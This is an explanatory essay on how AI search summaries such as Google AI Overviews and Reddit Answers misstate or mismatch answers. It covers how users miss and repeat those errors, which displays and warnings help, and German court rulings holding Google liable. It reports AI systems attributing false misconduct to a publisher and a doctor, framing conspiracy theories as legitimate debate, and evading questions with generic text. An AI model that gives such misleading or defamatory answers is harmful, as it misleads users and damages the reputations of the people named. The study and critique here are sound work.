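Google told The Daily Dot that other odd answers from the same week came from "extremely rare queries". Similar errors have happened since. In February 2025, an AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers (Shao, 2025, *New sources of inaccuracy?*).

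In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) examined what happens to ordinary posts in Reddit Answers, a tool that searches Reddit's discussions and writes one reply with quotations and links. They submitted 10,000 questions from 20 advice or support communities three times each, then compared the 30,000 answers with the threads the tool had retrieved, which contained 14.68 million comments.

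The tool strongly favoured comments that were already prominent and direct replies to the original post. It was more likely to use formal comments that told people what to do, and less likely to use accounts of personal experience. When it did use personal accounts, its wording often weakened them, and words such as "I" and "my" became much less common.

Those words can limit a claim. "I stopped taking it after a week and felt fine" describes one person's experience, but if a summary turns it into "You can stop after a week," it becomes advice to everyone, and a reader who repeats it can't restore the limit. The preference for direct replies could also hide corrections, because people usually post a correction under the comment they are correcting. This is an inference, since Goyal and colleagues measured which comments the tool selected, not whether it missed corrections.

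The tool often gave different answers to the same question on different attempts, mainly because it retrieved different threads. Two people could therefore bring conflicting summaries to the same discussion, each with links to real posts.

Forums can also influence an answer through the words people search for. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026) used examples from public forums and Google Trends to write searches about two conspiracy theories, and collected the results for a week in January 2026. One theory is that plans for "15-minute cities", which would put shops and services a short distance from people's homes, are really meant to monitor and control residents.

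The AI Overviews on 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate in 12.5% of cases. The overview for a search comparing 15-minute cities with "smart cities control" described critics as focused on control and the line between convenience and surveillance as blurred. Someone who had seen the theory on a forum could quote this as evidence of a real dispute. A Google spokesperson said that overviews, like ordinary search, are meant to match web content to the words in a query.

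Most overviews rejected the conspiracy theories, though they often said little more than that the theories were misinformation. The ranked results had faults too, including links to YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories. The researchers included some searches that a believer might type, so 12.5% is not the rate an ordinary user would encounter.

### Forum rules and the case for forums

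Some forums have tried to keep AI answers out. Stack Overflow, the question site for programmers, banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022, within days of the chatbot's release. Its moderators explained that the answers were often wrong but looked good, and that people could post them faster than volunteers could check them. The ban was hard to enforce because nobody could reliably tell which answers came from a chatbot. In 2023, many moderators went on strike after the company restricted their power to remove posts they suspected were AI-written.

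A ban also applies only to copied text. The traveller who writes "The 9:10 runs on Sundays" in their own words has not posted an AI answer, even though the mistake began with one.

Other communities need different rules. Some health forums discourage members from telling others what to do, but people come to House086 to discuss treatments and test results. Feng He suggests that members explain how they used AI in a post, where the information came from and whether others can check it. The forum had no settled practice of this kind. Its administrators launched a chatbot to interpret medical reports in 2024, let it fall out of use within months, and later warned members about AI while using it themselves.

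Posting a doubtful answer where others can see it can help expose a mismatch. A thread normally displays the question above the replies, which makes a mismatch easier to spot than in conversation, and more people have a chance to notice it. If each of five readers independently had a 40% chance of spotting a close mismatch, the chance that at least one would spot it would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The real figure is probably lower, because readers tend to miss the same things and those who notice an error don't always mention it. The poster may also have left out the original question or the AI system's exact words. Still, the correction about the lymphoma drug shows that one informed reader can be enough.

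This protection depends on people continuing to use forums. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) tracked 105,012 Reddit communities from January 2024 to July 2025, comparing those that AI Overviews could cite with adult communities that Google excludes from overviews. After Google expanded AI Overviews to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the citable communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult communities.

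Agarwal and Sen found that overviews generally reduce clicks to outside websites, but Reddit may be an exception because people want to read the discussion behind a summary. Comments increased 2.3 times as much in communities about opinions and personal experience as in communities about facts. That advantage disappeared after Google introduced AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving the search page. The researchers didn't judge the accuracy of the comments they counted, so the additional comments could have corrected mistakes or repeated them.

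The trend is less encouraging for factual questions. Zhang and colleagues cite research finding that questions on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. A programmer who gets a faulty answer in a private chat may never show it to anyone who would recognize the fault.

### How many mismatches might spread

A rough calculation shows how the steps between a search and a retelling combine. Suppose AI systems answer 1,000 questions and 5% of the answers fail to address the question. Suppose also that users notice 40% of these mismatches, and that they repeat one in five of the others to somebody else. If two thirds of retellings leave out any sign of how reliable the information is, about four of the original 1,000 answers go through every step:

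1,000 × 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.67 ≈ 4

| Step | Assumed share | Answers left | Evidence for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer doesn't address the question | 5% | 50 | Not measured for AI Overviews |
| The user doesn't notice | 60% | 30 | Measured by Zheng and colleagues for AI recommendations that broke a requirement |
| The user repeats it to someone | 20% | 6 | Not measured |
| The retelling leaves out its reliability | 67% | 4 | Measured by Graeber and colleagues for spoken forecasts |

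The number of mismatched answers that users pass on depends mostly on what share of answers are mismatches and what share of the unnoticed ones users repeat. Nobody has measured either share. If 2% of answers were mismatches, and users noticed half of them and repeated 5% of the rest, they would pass on fewer than one answer in 1,000. If 10% were mismatches, and users noticed a third of them and repeated half of the rest, they would pass on about 33 in 1,000. Between these cases, the assumed share of mismatches rises fivefold and the share repeated rises tenfold, while the share that users miss rises only from 50% to 67%.

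The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but a user who misses a mismatch because the answer seems especially clear may be more likely to repeat it. The last step assumes that each answer had a qualifier to lose. "Trains to Leeds run on Sundays" has none, but it still becomes a false statement when the traveller repeats it as an answer about the 9:10. The six repeated answers may therefore matter more than the four that lose a qualifier. The number of retellings also doesn't show how many people hear the mistake, since a remark at dinner might reach three people and a forum post thousands.

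None of these studies follows a misread answer from the search page to a retelling, and perhaps no study does. Shao wrote in 2025 that it was still unclear how groups reinforce or reject AI errors, and called for research to trace this. Researchers could adapt Graeber and colleagues' method by showing people an AI Overview that answers a question similar to the one asked, having them record a message for somebody else, and asking the listener whether the 9:10 runs on Sundays.

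## What helps users notice, and who is responsible when they do not

The traveller could avoid a wasted trip to the station if the search system showed which question it had answered, if the page displayed the timetable next to the answer, or if the traveller learned to check. Researchers have mostly tested such remedies on false statements, and only rarely on answers that don't match the question. In 2026, German courts began to decide when Google is legally responsible for the content of its summaries.

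### Stating the question, asking one, or declining

A heading that states the question the overview actually answers could help users notice a mismatch. If the system turned "9:10 leeds sunday" into a search for Sunday trains in general, the heading "Are there trains to Leeds on Sundays?" would make the missing "9:10" easier to spot. Repeating the traveller's own words would help less, because the search box already shows them. In Rogers and Norton's study, on-screen text helped viewers remember the question, but it showed the question the moderator had asked, not the one the speaker answered. No experiment seems to have tested a heading that states the question actually answered.

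A system could write this heading with the Ragas method, in which a model is given only the answer and generates a question that fits it. If the model were also given the original question, it might copy that question, and a mismatched answer would then appear to match. The method requires one more model call and adds a line of text, which some readers will skip.

The system could instead ask what the user wants, as Taylor's librarians did. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) found that good clarifying questions improved people's searches and their satisfaction, while mediocre and poor ones made things worse. Even a good question may make people less careful. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged when the assistant had first asked about their preferences, and 39% when it hadn't. At those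 rates, asking has to prevent more than a quarter of mismatches to reduce the number that users accept (0.39/0.52 = 0.75). The researchers had planted the faults, so the experiment couldn't measure how many a question would prevent. Asking also takes time from everyone, including people whose queries were already clear.

When the system hasn't found an answer, it can tell the user. In Kaate and colleagues' persona experiment, plain statements that the data were missing helped people answer correctly. The best reply to the traveller might be "I found Sunday trains to Leeds, but nothing about the 9:10", which includes both what the system found and what it didn't.

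Developers may worry that users will dislike replies that decline to answer. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Preferences*, Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 votes between pairs of chatbot replies. Refusals on ethical grounds won significantly less often than refusals based on technical limits, so people seem more tolerant of a system that is unable to answer than of one that is unwilling. But votes are a poor guide to whether a system should decline, because people may vote for an invented answer before they learn that it is invented. Declining also has a drawback, since a system that declined every question would be useless even though it never misled anyone.

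### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested which kinds of help improve people's fact-checking. The Google DeepMind team built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, quotes passages, reasons about each claim, gives a verdict and states its confidence. In ten experiments, each with a separate group of about 72 people, participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

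The main results come from 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. People without help judged these correctly 69.3% of the time. The fact-checker's verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time, so people who copied them would lower their accuracy. The only display that reliably improved people's accuracy was search results with quoted passages, which raised it to 73.3%.

This display worked because it helped when the fact-checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. When the hidden verdict was correct, showing the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdicts were 86% accurate when the fact-checker was right, but significantly less accurate than people without help when it was wrong.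 Showing a verdict with a confidence score also made people rely too much on the fact-checker, while showing a verdict alone did not measurably do so. This suggests that a wrong verdict misleads people when something else on the page makes it persuasive.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to help people check answers that an AI system had taken from science articles, such as where a study took place. They gave 162 people 15 answers each and made about 30% of the answers wrong, for example by changing a study's location from Scotland to Canada. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

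| Measure | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |

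The last two rows follow from the two above them. If 30% of the answers are wrong and people catch a share *e* of those, the share of correct judgements minus the share of answers accepted equals 0.6*e* − 0.3. For the explanation group, 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, so *e* is about 0.40, meaning the group caught about 40% of the wrong answers. This failure is hard to see in the group's overall accuracy, because accepting most answers gives mostly correct judgements when 70% of the answers are right.

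However, the researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, when they had actually told that AI to justify it. The AI sometimes objected anyway, but the 40% mainly reflects the effect of a one-sided explanation. Participants did not trust the explanations more than the article or the paragraphs, but those who saw explanations put more trust in the AI that had written the answers. They rated it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups.

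Three paragraphs can also leave out something important. For answers that were lists or summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the AI explanation. They seemed to do better than those with three paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance.

Both experiments tested false statements. Evidence will expose a mismatch between question and answer only if the system selects the right passage. If the page quoted the full Sunday timetable, the traveller would see that it has no 9:10. But a sentence chosen to support "Trains to Leeds run on Sundays" would match the answer and might reassure the traveller. The system should therefore choose passages that bear on the question, not just on its answer. Reading passages takes longer than reading a verdict, and a page full of quotations would lose much of the convenience that draws people to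 AI Overviews.

### Teaching and warning readers

Schools can teach people to check what they read online. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2022) tested six 50-minute lessons in American high schools. Students learned to leave an unfamiliar website and look it up on other sites, as professional fact-checkers do. The 271 students who took the lessons improved more at judging credibility than 228 similar students who did not. The researchers matched the two groups instead of assigning students at random, so some of the difference may have other causes.

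Lateral reading helps people judge who is behind a page. It could show the traveller that the timetable comes from the rail operator, but not that the answer leaves out the 9:10. To catch a mismatch, readers need the habit of picking out the conditions in their own question and looking for each one in the answer. Instructions alone may not establish this habit. Zheng and colleagues told participants to check each recommendation against the requirements, but they still usually failed to name the requirement that was broken.

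Practice may help more. Over several rounds of Jain and colleagues' research, people working without help improved from an average accuracy of 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences, although some of the rise may reflect which participants stayed. By then, the evidence display no longer made a measurable difference on the difficult sentences. The full display with verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate than no help. A display that suits beginners may therefore hinder experienced users.

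Warnings are easier to provide than lessons, but they are weak. Jain and colleagues warned participants in several places that the fact-checker's summaries and evidence could be misleading and that its verdicts could be wrong. Participants still relied too much on the more persuasive displays.

A general warning can also make people doubt true claims. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports three survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks and media literacy advice reduced belief in false claims, but also in true ones.

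Warnings that make people reject correct and incorrect answers alike do more harm than good when most answers are correct. Suppose a warning makes people reject an extra 10% of each. If 91 of every 100 answers are correct, as Oumi found for AI Overviews on hard factual questions, the warning will make people reject about ten correct answers for every incorrect one (9.1 against 0.9). Warnings attached to particular doubtful answers should do better. Irons and colleagues cite an experiment in which first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", lowered trust in an AI system but made users more accurate.

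### The publisher and the professor

Helping readers check answers does little for someone whom an AI Overview falsely accuses. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious practices, such as trapping customers in subscriptions and often changing its name.

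The publisher and a subsidiary went to LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, and gave sworn evidence that they had no connection with other companies the overview had linked them to. The first source the overview cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher. When the publisher complained in February, Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form. Three weeks later, Google asked for more information. On May 28 the court issued an interim injunction banning Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

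German law distinguishes direct responsibility for an infringement from indirect responsibility for contributing to one. Vetrugno (2026) explains that courts have long applied the indirect kind to ordinary search engines. Under that rule, a search engine has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation, because it can't be expected to investigate every page it lists.

The Munich court held Google directly responsible because it considered the overview Google's own statement. The overview organised the material under its own headings, answered "yes" and gave readers instructions. Above all, it contained claims that were on none of the linked pages. The court reasoned that Google controls the system and can compare an overview with its sources without contacting the people who wrote them. It added that if Google weren't responsible, the publisher might have had nobody to sue, since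 no website had made the false connection.

The judges suggested that Google's duty to check might begin only when someone complains, but they didn't need to decide this because the publisher had complained. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by a German law firm, suggests that the duty to check may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement an overview is. The court did not limit the duty to obvious violations, so companies may have to investigate many more complaints.

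The regional court in Aachen took a similar view on September 24, in a case about Google's AI Mode. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that a doctor learned what AI Mode produced when his name was searched with the German word for suspension from work. The answer said he had been suspended, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google the same day, but Google said it would take no action, and a lawyer's letter also failed. The court then banned the statements and observed that Google would have found the doctor's objections justified if it had put them to its own AI.

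In both cases, the system had used material about somebody else, much as it might confuse two builders with the same name. Readers couldn't have found the error by comparing the answer with the question, because the false answer "Yes, this shop is known for dubious practices" addresses the question exactly.

Google said in June that it would appeal against the Munich ruling, which was not yet final. DW's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the company invests heavily in AI Overviews to ensure that "the vast majority of answers provide accurate information". Pfitzer's article from October mentions no appeal in the Aachen case. Both decisions came from interim proceedings in lower courts, so higher courts may still rule differently.

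### What the courts assumed about readers

In Munich, Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. It said that sensible users can see from the links where a summary comes from, can check it, and know not to trust AI blindly.

The court accepted that this might be true but did not think it removed Google's responsibility. It compared AI Overviews with newspaper front pages. A publisher can be liable for a front-page statement that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the front page. The overview was also complete in itself and gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to check. The court added that the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if people had to open every link.

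Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a case against Google brought by the distributor of a well-known perfume. People who asked for cheaper imitations of the perfume got an AI-generated list of them, and the distributor claimed that Google was misusing its trademarks. The court ruled that Google was only providing the technical means of presenting other websites' content, and was not using the names in its own advertising. According to Grünecker, the court emphasised that users understand these texts to be summaries of other websites.

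A Frankfurt court had made a different assumption in September 2025. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit* reports that plastic surgeons had objected to an AI Overview about penis enlargement. The judges found it "ultimately not false" when read in its full context, but they thought a false overview could amount to unfair obstruction of competitors. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, that reasoning lets companies use antitrust law against false AI texts.

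The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts were answering different legal questions. Someone can understand that an overview summarises other people's pages, as the Berlin court assumed, and still not open any of them, as the Munich court expected. The Pew data support the Munich court's view, since panel members clicked a cited source on only about 1% of visits to pages with an overview. The Frankfurt approach depends on people reading the whole text, but the readers who missed corrections in *Pushback in a Haystack* show that many people don't read all of it.

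### Who should check

Leaving checks to users makes some sense, because they know what they need the answer for and how much a mistake would harm them. Someone looking up an actor's age can reasonably accept a small risk of error if the system could remove it only by declining more questions. Grünecker also warns that if the law treated every generated answer as the provider's own statement, companies might restrict their systems too much. And links help the few people who open them. In the Munich case, anyone who read the first source could have seen that it didn't mention the publisher.

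But a warning and links don't protect somebody other people are reading about. The publisher can't make its customers check. Leaving the checking to readers is also wasteful. If 10,000 people each spent two minutes checking the same claim, they would spend more than 330 hours on it, whereas Google could compare the text with its sources automatically. Because the system writes a new text for each search, Google would have to check each one, but it can build the comparison into the process. For false statements, especially about people, the Munich court's answer therefore seems better.

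The work of catching mismatches should be divided differently. Only the traveller knows for certain what "9:10 leeds sunday" meant, and they can check an answer for "9:10" in seconds. But they can't see how the system rewrote their query, and Google can. It would be reasonable to expect Google to show which question the overview answers, and the traveller to compare that question with their own.

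None of these rulings requires Google to do so. The publisher and the doctor sued to protect their reputations, the perfume distributor to protect its trademarks, and the surgeons to protect their position in the market. They were not searchers who had received a poor answer. A traveller who misses lunch because of the answer "Trains to Leeds run on Sundays" could not rely on the same reasoning, because the statement is true and damages nobody's reputation.

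Even readers who are physically harmed by false information may find it hard to win a case. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a column in the Austrian newspaper *Krone* that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said two to five minutes. A woman followed the advice and was hurt. The court ruled that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The decision covered only product liability for a printed newspaper, and it is an open question how courts would treat an AI Overview that gave the same advice.

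Liability for false statements could make mismatches more common. If someone asks whether a particular shop is a scam, Google may now be fined for a false "yes". A general paragraph on how to recognise online scams carries much less legal risk but doesn't answer the question. Declining to answer would be just as safe and more honest, but the general paragraph looks more like an answer, and users may rate it more highly.
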